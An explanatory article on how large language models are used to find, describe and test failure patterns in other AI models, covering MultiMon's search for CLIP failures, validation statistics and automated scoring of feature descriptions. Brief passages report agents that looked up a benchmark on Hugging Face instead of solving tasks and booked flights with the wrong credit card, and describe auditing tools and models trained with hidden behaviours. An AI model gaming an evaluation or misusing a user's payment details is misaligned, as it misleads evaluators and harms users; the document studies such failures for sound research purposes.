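# Using large language models to find and explain failure patterns in other AI models

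## What failure patterns are and how one model describes another's

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help people find out where another AI model goes wrong. The model under study is called the *target model*, and the LLM that reads the evidence and proposes a pattern is the *explainer* (some researchers write "proposer" or "scout"). Researchers show the explainer a batch of the target model's errors, or readings of its internal state, and ask what the items have in common. The explainer answers in a sentence or two of plain English, for example that the target model miscounts objects in dark pictures or misreads sentences that contain "not". This answer is a hypothesis that may hold only for the batch, and most of the work is checking whether it holds more widely.

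### From failure cases to failure patterns

A *failure case* is one input on which the target gives a wrong or unwanted output. A *failure pattern* is a description in words that covers many failure cases and predicts new ones. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) calls these patterns "systematic failures". *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them "failure modes" and adds that they should capture how the model fails, beyond what the input is about. For example, "gets chemistry questions wrong" only names a topic, while "drops the minus sign when a question asks for an energy change" describes an error that somebody could fix.

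*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a real case from medical imaging as motivation. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have relied on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapse can be life-threatening. A folder of misread X-rays shows a hospital that the model makes mistakes, but a description such as "misses collapsed lungs when there is no drain" also lets staff identify which future patients need a second reader.

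People also use the description of a failure to decide what to do next, so a wrong description can lead them to the wrong response. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a carmaker whose engineers conclude that their detector misses stop signs in snow. The company might collect more snowy photographs or delay the launch in snowy regions. If the detector works just as well in snow, that effort is wasted, and retraining may make the detector worse elsewhere. The same problem arises with *agents*, language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. If an agent never delivers a report, the calculation may have been too hard, or the agent may have finished it and stopped before saving the file. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that these failures need different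 repairs, although the benchmark score is the same in both cases.

People can write such descriptions themselves, and did so before language models could do it well. One reason to use a language model is the volume of text. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, which produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs (a token is a word or a piece of one). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person working full-time would need about sixty years to read them. The team used a language model to help inspect the logs of four benchmarks and found behaviour that nobody had reported. Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, instead of solving the task. Others booked flights with the wrong credit card.

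Searching for fixed phrases is cheaper, but it misses too much. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues looked for refusals in the logs of hacking exercises by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They caught a few, but when they read some transcripts, they found clear refusals that contained none of those words. Phrase searches and fixed test sets also require someone to know what to look for. Tong and colleagues argue that heavily tested systems still fail after release partly because evaluators struggle to think of every failure beforehand. A language model that starts from raw errors does not need a list of possible failures in advance.

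### Evidence, explainer, filter, test

The *evidence* is what the explainer reads. Often it is a set of inputs with the target's outputs, both right and wrong. For an agent it is usually the *trace*, the full record of a run with its reasoning, tool calls and results. Evidence can also come from the target's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *feature* is a direction or unit in those activations that responds to some kind of input, such as text about the military. Because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that splits activations into many features, with only a few active at once. The explainer then reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common, as in the pipeline from the research group EleutherAI.

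A person or program must choose which items the explainer sees side by side. Most methods do this with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent inputs, so that similar inputs get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b*, treated as vectors, is their *cosine similarity*, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). This is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

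The explainer returns a list of candidate descriptions, usually after reading only a small part of the data. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 how two collections of text differ, but showed it only five samples from each because it could take in so little text at once. The candidates therefore need to be checked against a larger sample. A *validator*, a model or program that decides whether a description holds for a given item, goes through that sample, and a *filter* discards candidates that fit the successes as often as the failures. A *judge*, by contrast, is a language model that grades an output, an explanation or a report, which researchers need when they have no answer key.

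The *test* uses *held-out data*, meaning data that the explainer did not see when it proposed the pattern. This matters because a long list of guesses will contain some that look right by luck. If an explainer proposes 60 worthless candidates and each has a one-in-twenty chance of passing the filter, about three will pass, and their descriptions will be as convincing as those of real patterns. Dubois and colleagues likewise recommend that people who read logs explore them for ideas, then do a systematic analysis to get rigorous evidence.

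### An invented example: the leap day

In an invented example, a scheduling assistant answers questions about dates. It gives 13 as the number of days between 20 February and 5 March 2024, but the right answer is 14. Its developers collect 12 wrong answers of this sort, add some right ones for contrast, and pass them all to an explainer. The explainer's candidate explanations include "fails on long intervals", "fails when the question mentions a birthday" and "fails when the interval crosses a leap day". Long intervals and birthdays are just as common among the right answers, so the filter drops those two candidates. The developers then test the leap-day candidate by writing 100 new questions and checking the assistant's answers against calendar software.

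| New questions | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 intervals that cross a leap day | 31 | 19 | 62% |
| 50 intervals that do not | 4 | 46 | 8% |

The pattern is associated with failure in this example. The error rate is 62 per cent in the first row of the table and 8 per cent in the second, a gap of 54 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.62 × 0.38/50 + 0.08 × 0.92/50), or about 8 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 39 to 69 points. The second row matters as much as the first, because 31 errors in 50 would not link the pattern to failure if the assistant got six in ten of all date questions wrong.

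This step matters even when a description fits the collected errors well. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs from an object detector's test set and asked them to describe, for each group, where the detector does badly. The team then gathered photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that type of object in general. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 51 per cent were correct. The figure was highest, at 73 per cent, for descriptions of groups put together by Domino, and was 35 per cent for descriptions of a random handful of errors. Among descriptions based on the study's two grouping methods, 61 per cent were correct overall and 60 per cent were correct when at least 15 of the 20 photographs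 shown matched the description, so a close fit to those photographs did not help. This is probably because such methods are built to return errors, so they show the worst members of a group on which the detector may do well overall. The describers were people, and a language model might do better or worse, but the 35 per cent figure is a reason to be cautious about descriptions that a chatbot writes from a random batch of errors.

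A real association can also leave most of the errors unexplained. Suppose one in ten of the questions that users actually ask crosses a leap day. Out of 1,000 questions, the assistant makes 62 errors on the 100 that cross one and 72 on the other 900. Its error rate is much higher on the leap-day questions, but more than half of its errors occur on the others.

The table doesn't show whether the leap day causes the failures. Every interval that crosses a leap day also runs past the end of February, and the assistant may have trouble with any interval that does so. The developers can test this with a *counterfactual edit*, a change to one part of an input to see whether the target's behaviour changes. They change the year in the question from 2024 to 2023 and keep the day and month the same. If the errors disappear, the leap day was responsible, and if they persist, the end of February is the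 more likely cause.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, warn that their system, which proposes and checks differences between two sets of texts, finds correlation, not causation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes the same distinction for claims about the inside of a model. It separates the claim that a neuron (a single unit of a network) responds to all and only the texts about some concept from the claim that the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the target model will do when the input changes. Here, "cause" means only a property of the input that makes the behaviour appear or disappear. Identifying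 such a cause doesn't establish what happens inside the model or which training data produced the behaviour.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes another standard, which is whether a doctor or other expert can use an explanation to notice that the model has made a mistake. This is closer to what users need but much harder to measure by machine, which may be why prediction is the more convenient standard for automated work.

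**Where does the failure stop?** The description could be too wide. The assistant got 19 of the 50 leap-day questions right. If nearly all of those 19 covered more than a year, and the assistant uses a calculator for such long spans, then "crosses a leap day within a span of less than a year" would predict its failures better. The description could also be too narrow. If the four errors in the other row all involve the end of February 1900, the assistant may be adding a leap day that never existed, because 1900 was not a leap year although it is divisible by four. The underlying fault would then be in how the assistant applies the leap-year rule.

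To find where a failure pattern ends, an explainer needs to see similar cases that fall just outside it, and researchers have chosen different cases to show. In ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues pair failures at the edge of a group with the most similar questions that the target answered correctly. In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues use similar-looking failures from other groups. Successes show where the target starts to get things right, while other failures show where a different repair is needed. For example, "Stops after computing without delivering the required file" should cover an agent that forgot to save but exclude one that tried to save and hit an error. It is also hard to check a description against its whole group, because nobody has labelled, for instance, every photograph with snow in it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that looks for all the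 examples that match a given description, so that developers can test the whole group instead of only the examples they noticed first.

### How the methods developed

Early methods dealt mostly with association. In 2022 Domino grouped images and medical recordings on which classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) did badly. It was the first method of its kind to describe the groups in words, and it found 36 per cent of 1,235 weak groups that its makers already knew about. In the same year Zhong, Snell and colleagues had GPT-3 describe how two text collections differ, a method that applies to errors when one collection holds the inputs a model got wrong. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI cautioned that even high-scoring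 ones only described a correlation. Also in 2023, Tong and colleagues used language models to name 14 failures of the text encoder in CLIP, a model on which many image generators depend. Since 2025, agents have done more of the experimenting. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an *auditor*, a language model agent that questions or tests a target over many steps. The auditor holds simulated conversations with the target, and a judge scores the transcripts. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models with hidden behaviours to measure how often such an agent finds them. When an agent fails a task, ProbeAgent, from November 2026, builds new tasks around a suspected cause and runs the same agent again to see whether the error returns. Across 22 pairings of a model with its supporting software, it collected 1,244 failures and condensed them into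 536 descriptions.

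## Finding failures where a model treats different inputs as the same

MultiMon, which Tong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, was an early system that started from raw evidence and produced tested descriptions of failures. It targeted CLIP's text encoder, which turns a caption into an embedding. Image generators that depended on CLIP worked from this embedding, so a distinction that the encoder blurred was likely to be missing from the image too.

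MultiMon can find errors without knowing the right answers, which researchers normally need. It looks for what Tong and colleagues call *erroneous agreement*, where a model gives the same output for inputs that require different ones. Suppose a generator draws the same picture for "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books". No picture fits both captions, so at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though this doesn't show which one. The captions must exclude each other, not just differ in meaning, because one picture can fit both "a red cup" and "a cup on a table".

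Generating images for every pair of captions would be too slow, since some of the systems in the study took over a minute per output. MultiMon therefore searches by comparing the captions' CLIP embeddings, without running a generator. If two captions have nearly the same embedding, the generator gets nearly the same input for both and will probably produce similar outputs.

### How the search picks its pairs

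MultiMon searches for pairs of captions that CLIP treats as alike but that differ in meaning. It measures both properties with cosine similarity, using CLIP's embeddings for the first and those of a *reference encoder*, the text-only model DistilRoBERTa, for the second. It keeps only pairs whose reference similarity is below 0.7, then takes the 150 with the highest CLIP similarity.

As a made-up example, the shelf captions might have a CLIP similarity of 0.95 and a reference similarity of 0.65. The reference similarity is below the limit of 0.7, so the pair could be one of the 150 selected. "A nice house" and "a lovely house" might also score 0.95 with CLIP, but their reference similarity would be perhaps 0.9, so they would be excluded. Tong and colleagues set the limit low to keep out such duplicates, although they knew it would also exclude many pairs with different meanings.

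The captions came from MS-COCO, a set of photographs with human-written descriptions, and SNLI, a set of sentences for testing logical inference. The 616,767 MS-COCO captions make about 190 billion pairs, and the search found 2,131,440 erroneous agreements among them. It found 33,922 among the pairs from SNLI's 157,351 sentences. Only 150 pairs fitted into the explainer's prompt, so for MS-COCO the explainer received about one in 14,000 of the erroneous agreements. Those 150 were the most extreme cases, so they could exclude examples of a fault that produces many moderately similar pairs.

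### From pairs to descriptions and back

The explainer first receives the 150 pairs with an instruction to memorise them. It is then told that an embedding model encodes these sentences very similarly although they convey different concepts, and asked to identify as many general types of failure in them as possible. Each type should be specific enough for someone to write new examples from it, and should concern differences that matter in a picture. The prompt also includes the instruction to "stick to the examples".

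For pairs like the one about the shelf, GPT-4 answered that embedding models may fail to distinguish sentences with quantifiers such as "few", "some" or "many". A second prompt gives this description to a language model, usually GPT-4 again, and asks for 41 new pairs of captions that describe different images but that a model with this fault might encode similarly. Two rounds give 82 pairs, which for quantifiers included "a bowl with many apples" and "a bowl with few apples". MultiMon embeds each new pair with CLIP and counts a success if the similarity is above 0.88. Of the quantifier pairs, 98.7 per cent succeeded. If GPT-4 had misjudged what CLIP confuses, many of these pairs would have fallen short of that threshold.

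### What three explainers found in 2023

Tong and colleagues queried each explainer three times and pooled its answers. GPT-4 found 14 patterns, Claude v1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8. The table gives the success rates for some of these patterns. GPT-4 wrote all the new pairs. A dash means the explainer did not propose the pattern.

| Pattern | A pair that GPT-4 wrote | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
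|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | a bowl with many / few apples | 98.7% | 43.9% | – |
| Swapped roles | a man teaching a woman / a woman teaching a man | 91.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Presence or absence | a sky with / without clouds | 91.5% | 96.1% | – |
| Position | a cat sitting on top of / underneath a car | 89.6% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Number | two / four children playing soccer | 72.0% | – | 68.5% |
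| Action or state | a dog barking at the mailman / sleeping on the porch | 41.5% | 59.8% | – |

GPT-4's description of the negation pattern had a 100 per cent success rate, and 11 of GPT-4's 14 patterns succeeded more than half the time. The patterns found depended on the corpus as well as on the model describing them. Confusion between past, present and future appeared only in MS-COCO, and confusion about numbers only in SNLI.

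The count of 14 overstates the number of distinct patterns, because negation overlaps with presence or absence, and "subtle differences" is close to the rule used to select the pairs. Descriptions grouped under the same name can also differ in meaning. Tong and colleagues list one of Claude's descriptions under homonyms (words with several meanings), but it is about metaphor and abstract language. It scored 47.9 per cent, against 1.2 per cent for GPT-4's description of actual homonyms.

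The success rate also depends on which model writes the new pairs. When GPT-3.5 wrote them from GPT-4's quantifier description, the rate fell from 98.7 per cent to zero. With GPT-4's homonym description, Claude's pairs succeeded 51.1 per cent of the time, while GPT-4's own pairs almost never did. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that CLIP handles the distinction well, because the pairs may have been badly written.

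An evaluator can focus the search on a particular use. Tong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 pick out pairs whose difference would matter for self-driving cars, and GPT-4 found five failure patterns in these pairs. Four had success rates above 95 per cent. The fifth, which covered attributes of objects, such as whether a pedestrian or a cyclist is crossing the street, had a success rate of 41 per cent.

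### Whether similar embeddings mean wrong pictures

MultiMon uses CLIP similarity both to select its evidence and to score the new pairs, but this is only partly circular. The language model that writes the new pairs has no access to CLIP's embeddings, so a high score shows that the description predicts which captions CLIP places close together. It doesn't show that this closeness is an error, because the new pairs aren't required to pass the reference encoder's test. For example, GPT-4's quantifier pairs include "a table with several books" and "a table with a few books", and a picture of four books would fit both. The pattern "near synonyms" is likely to produce more pairs like this.

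Shared wording can also raise the score. The two shelf captions share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of similarity thresholds in agent software, suggests how much this matters. In its texts, a sentence and its reversal had an average overlap of about 0.72, while a sentence and a faithful rewording had an average of 0.06. Without controlling for overlap, reversing the meaning moved the embedding less than rewording did in all 180 cases. When the comparison was matched for overlap, reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 cases. MultiMon doesn't match for overlap, and its published examples look vulnerable to this effect. Captions with swapped roles contain exactly the same words and score 91.5 per cent, while the captions about the dog share three of nine words and belong to a pattern that scores 41.5 per cent.

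Human labels best address the circularity because they don't depend on CLIP. Two of the researchers judged images for 100 caption pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline, without knowing which were which. The baseline used the same prompts but gave the explainer random MS-COCO pairs. The images came from Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, with the generator chosen at random for each pair. The labellers saw one image at a time with both captions and chose the caption that fitted it, or neither. A pair counted as a failure if they matched at least one of its two images to the wrong caption or to neither. 80 per cent of MultiMon's pairs failed, compared with about 20 per cent of the baseline's. The labellers thought about 9 per cent of MultiMon's pairs described visually identical scenes, so there were few bad pairs despite the missing check on meaning.

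This supports the method as a whole more than it supports any single description. The hundred pairs cover 14 patterns, or about seven pairs each, and Tong and colleagues don't report the labels by pattern. They also used the labels to set the threshold at 0.88, where the failure rate jumped to about 65 per cent. Around a third of the pairs near the threshold therefore gave correct pictures, but those just above it still count as successes for the method.

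The labels also don't identify the cause of a failure. A generator may draw the wrong number of birds because it is bad at counting, even if the encoder represents the number correctly. Baseline captions such as "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" don't require counting, so some of the gap between 80 and 20 per cent may come from harder prompts rather than from the encoder.

Two embeddings can be very similar and still contain the difference between their inputs. The lists (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.989, although one rises and the other falls. In *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) found a real case in CLIP's image encoder, using pairs of photographs that differ only in whether an object is to the left or right of another. The paired embeddings had an average similarity above 0.99, and CLIP matched the photographs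 to captions at chance level. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives images through the same encoder, got 99 per cent right. The embeddings therefore contained the information, but CLIP's way of comparing them did not detect it.

The selection rule can still predict well where a model will fail. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies it to images, choosing pairs whose similarity is above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar search with limits of 0.9 and 0.55. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on the benchmark from *Eyes Wide Shut?* and found that it answered correctly for both images in only 25.3 per cent of pairs, about the same as guessing. High similarity predicted failure on this benchmark but not with the left and right photographs, so the model's final output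 needs to be checked for each candidate pair.

### Whether the explainer reads the evidence

Researchers already knew some of CLIP's weaknesses in 2023, including its neglect of word order, and GPT-4's training data may have described them. If GPT-4 were only repeating known faults, it would produce a plausible list for CLIP but be useless on an unfamiliar model. To test this, Tong and colleagues removed the caption pairs and sent GPT-4 the rest of the prompt. It named only 2 of the 14 patterns, homonyms and subtle differences, and their average success rate was 29.3 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the 14 patterns it found with the pairs.

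Those two averages cover different patterns, so it is fairer to compare only the two patterns that GPT-4 named in both runs. With the pairs, the success rate for subtle differences rose from 53.7 to 86.6 per cent, while the rate for homonyms fell from 4.9 to 1.2 per cent, a difference of about three pairs in 82. There is stronger evidence that the pairs helped in the other 12 patterns. GPT-4 named none of them without the pairs, not even negation, which researchers had already documented in other language encoders.

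A model that doesn't mention a known fault when asked without examples may still recognise it from a few examples and repeat the standard account. A harder test would use a target model with an unfamiliar fault and check whether the description changes to match it.

Tong and colleagues repeated every step with T5, a text-only language model from Google, in place of CLIP. GPT-4 found eight patterns, with an average success rate of 77.3 per cent. Two of them did not appear in CLIP: confusion between pronouns such as "he" and "they", and between times of day such as sunrise and midnight. Prompts based on these two patterns produced wrong pictures from DeepFloyd, an image generator that uses T5, but not from Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP. The published pictures are a few chosen examples, but they suggest that GPT-4 based its descriptions on the evidence.

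The explaining model also reports failures when there is little to find. Tong and colleagues note that GPT-4 always returned a list of failures, even in the baseline, where the caption pairs were picked at random. Measuring how often such a list has no real content requires a null control.

Tong and colleagues also took 27 prompts that had failed on CLIP-based systems and tried them on two generators with other encoders. Of these prompts, 70.8 per cent produced failures on DeepFloyd and 69.3 per cent on DALL-E 3, whose encoder OpenAI has not disclosed. The researchers suggest that different encoders share blind spots because of their training data. Alternatively, these prompts may be hard for any generator. The prompts came from figures illustrating failures in an early version of the paper, and the test included no ordinary prompts for comparison. If generators without CLIP also fail on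 these prompts, CLIP may not fully explain the failures of CLIP-based systems.

### Failures that the search misses

Searching for erroneous agreement reveals a failure only if the model encodes two different inputs almost identically. If an image generator draws six fingers on every hand, the search misses the error because it does not come from confusing two captions. The search also misses cases where a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question. Methods that collect and cluster wrong answers can find many other errors, but they need a way to tell which answers are wrong.

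The rule also misses failures that the reference encoder shares with CLIP, because both similarities are high and the rule discards the pair. Text encoders often treat sentences with different meanings as similar. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose encoders fail a simple test in which a sentence should be closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested encoders with small edits to sentences and found that they failed in 29 per cent of cases with negation and 21 per cent with swapped roles.

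MultiMon still found both of these faults in CLIP, because it needs only a small number of pairs among billions to score below 0.7. It would miss a blind spot that the two encoders shared completely. The reference encoder can also err in the other direction and give a low score to two captions that mean the same thing. The search then records a failure even though CLIP is right.

### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

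MultiMon's results are for models from 2023, and developers have since changed the text encoder, the part of the generator that it tested. *oboro* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL rely on CLIP, while the later Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 add T5, and Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Google's language model Gemma. *GRAN-TED* (2025) lists other generators that use features from large language models.

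Generators now handle simple prompts about number and position much better. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) notes that scores on GenEval, which tests objects, colours, counts and positions, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. For position alone, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports 0.85 for the generator it introduces, against 0.22 for FLUX.1 Dev, which uses both CLIP and T5, so adding T5 to CLIP was evidently not enough by itself.

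Errors with negation have been harder to fix. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared images from paired prompts, such as one that puts an ambulance on a road and one that says no ambulance is there. Human annotators checked 600 pairs of images from two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. The excluded item was still visible in 87.3 per cent of the images from negated prompts.

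For a wider comparison, Gautam and colleagues automatically scored six generators on a scale from 0, where negation changes nothing, to 1, where it works perfectly. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. These scores are better for ranking models than for judging how often they succeed, because the annotators rated 6.2 per cent of cases as clear successes, compared with 0.5 per cent under the automatic measure.

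*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of negation from the general difficulty of a prompt. It tested 11 open configurations with matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", both of which required a cup to appear. Nine configurations did worse on the negated prompts. For colours, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 31.3 per cent. Across the whole benchmark, the image showed what the prompt had forbidden in 41.5 per cent of the failed requirements.

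A model can fail in this way even when its encoder retains the word "not". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that adding "not" to a concept shifts its CLIP-style text embedding by 31 per cent of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction, so the trouble lies in how the model uses the embedding afterwards.

An experiment by Elfatairy and colleagues suggests the same. When they gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a version of CLIP's text encoder trained to handle negation, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent. The two runs also differed in another setting, so this is only weak evidence. The result is consistent with a 2023 warning by Tong and colleagues that repairing CLIP would not be enough, because developers would have to retrain most generators on the new embeddings.

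Image generators can still do much better when a language model rewrites the prompt first. Hu and colleagues wrote 801 very hard prompts, such as one asking for 23 dice that add up to 131, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 satisfied all the requirements in 14.9 per cent of the scored tasks. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, this rose to 33.0 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for the best image generator working alone. The success rate rose from 13.2 to 24.3 per cent on tasks about quantity and precision, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 per cent on spatial tasks. These recent benchmarks all test difficulties that people chose beforehand, so they can't show which unexpected confusions a search like MultiMon's would find in 2026 encoders.

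## Describing a model's internal features in words

MultiMon can show that a model encodes two captions almost identically, but not what the model computes from either of them. To study that, researchers look at the features in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder often splits a single layer's activations into tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them. They call this *automated interpretability*.

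Researchers first run the target on a large collection of text and record how strongly the feature responds to each token. They then show an explainer the passages with the strongest responses and ask what the passages have in common. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give an example from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. One feature responds to "Development", as in "Economic Development Corporation", in all three passages they print for it. The explainer described the feature as nouns and phrases about economic concepts, development and business. That description is much broader than what the three passages show, but the feature might also respond more weakly to other business words. Researchers score such descriptions to find out whether they fit.

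### Three ways to score a description

The common scores all measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its description, without having seen those activations.

*Simulation* comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-2 in May 2023. The predicting model estimates how strongly the feature responds to each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the estimates *p* and the real activations *a*:

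*r* = Σ(*p* − mean *p*)(*a* − mean *a*) / √(Σ(*p* − mean *p*)² × Σ(*a* − mean *a*)²)

The correlation between a feature's estimated and actual activations is 1 when the two rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. If six tokens have activations of 0, 0, 0, 7, 9 and 0, and the estimates are 0, 0, 0, 8, 8 and 0, the correlation is 0.99. Estimates of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0 would get the same score, because correlation ignores scale.

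By this measure, OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, or about one neuron in 300. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and then revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs an estimate for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tasks that need less compute and have yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, the predicting model reads several passages and picks out those that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. In one example from the fuzzing prompt, the description is about positions in American football, specifically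 the tight end. The marks are correct in a passage where "tight end" is marked, but not in one where "about" and "men" are marked.

Detection scores depend heavily on which non-activating passages the researchers include. Suppose the scheduling assistant from the leap-day example has a feature that responds to dates in late February. Its developers collect ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't, and test two descriptions of it. Each description's score is the average of the share of activating texts that the predicting model picks and the share of other texts that it correctly leaves out. With yes-or-no answers, this equals the *area under the curve* (AUC), which many papers report. Guessing gives 50 per cent on average.

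| Description | Activating texts picked | Random texts picked | Score | Texts with other dates picked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dates" | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| "dates in late February" | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 1 of 10 | 85% |

The description "dates" scores (10/10 + 9/10) / 2, or 95 per cent, when tested against random texts, which is higher than the more accurate description's score. Few random texts contain a date, so the test hardly penalises a description that is too broad. When the other ten texts all contain dates from other months, "dates" does no better than guessing. Developers who saw only the first score might suspect every date calculation instead of those around the end of February.

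### From a description to a suspected failure

A feature description becomes a hypothesis about a failure when the feature is active on inputs that the target model gets wrong and the description suggests why. In a well-known case that the research lab Transluce published in 2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B tended to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce had already used language models to describe the model's neurons. According to Heap and colleagues, it sampled several descriptions per neuron and trained a small model on the best ones, so that generating descriptions took little compute. Transluce's tool Monitor then used the descriptions to group the neurons that were active during an answer.

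For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, these groups included neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. The Bible neurons may explain the error, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers set such neurons to zero, the model gave the right answer.

The intervention changed the answer, so it is better evidence than the descriptions alone, but it doesn't prove that the model was treating the numbers as verses. A neuron that responds most strongly to Bible verses may respond to other things too, such as software versions, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8. Testing the model on 200.8 and 200.11 could help distinguish these explanations, because no book of the Bible has 200 chapters. If the model made the same mistake, version numbers or something similar would be a more likely explanation.

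Even a confident description of a feature is weak evidence about the model's behaviour unless an intervention has tested it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described. OpenAI had given a reason to expect this. A neuron that responds to full stops could help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and a description of the texts that activate it would be the same either way. OpenAI hoped to explain whole circuits, which are groups of components that work together, and agents have since begun to analyse them.

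### High scores in untrained models

If a good score showed that a feature reflected something the model had learned, features from an untrained model should score badly. Heap and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random parameters, which can't do anything useful with language. Some of these versions were the models before training, and others were trained models whose parameters the team had replaced with random numbers. The team sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored their descriptions.

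In many settings, the random versions got fuzzing scores similar to those of the trained models, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This is probably because a random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern of numbers, which a sparse autoencoder can pick up. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one feature responded to the word "papers", and the explainer described it accurately. The team tested a control in which a trained model received new random numbers each time a word occurred, so that the word no longer had a consistent pattern. Scores fell close to chance, which supports this explanation.

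Descriptions of a random network's features can therefore be correct even though the features reveal nothing about what a model learns in training. To distinguish trained networks from random ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using *entropy*, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the activation that falls on a given token. Entropy is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and grows as the activation spreads. It rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

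Someone investigating a failure can use the same two checks. A feature that responds only to the word "February" would probably also score well in an untrained copy of the scheduling assistant. A feature that responds to "29/2", "the last day of winter term" and "two days before 2 March" is much better evidence that the assistant has learned something about that part of the calendar.

### Scores that change with the sample

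Scores can also change when nothing about the target does. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one step of the process at a time. They changed the text collection, the random draw of texts that activate the feature, the explainer, and the wording of the description. For each change they calculated the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

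ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much a feature's score changes when the researchers repeat the process with a different choice. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and an ICC near zero means a feature's score in one run is almost no help in predicting its score in the next. ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero. The results for Apertus-8B were as follows.

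| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
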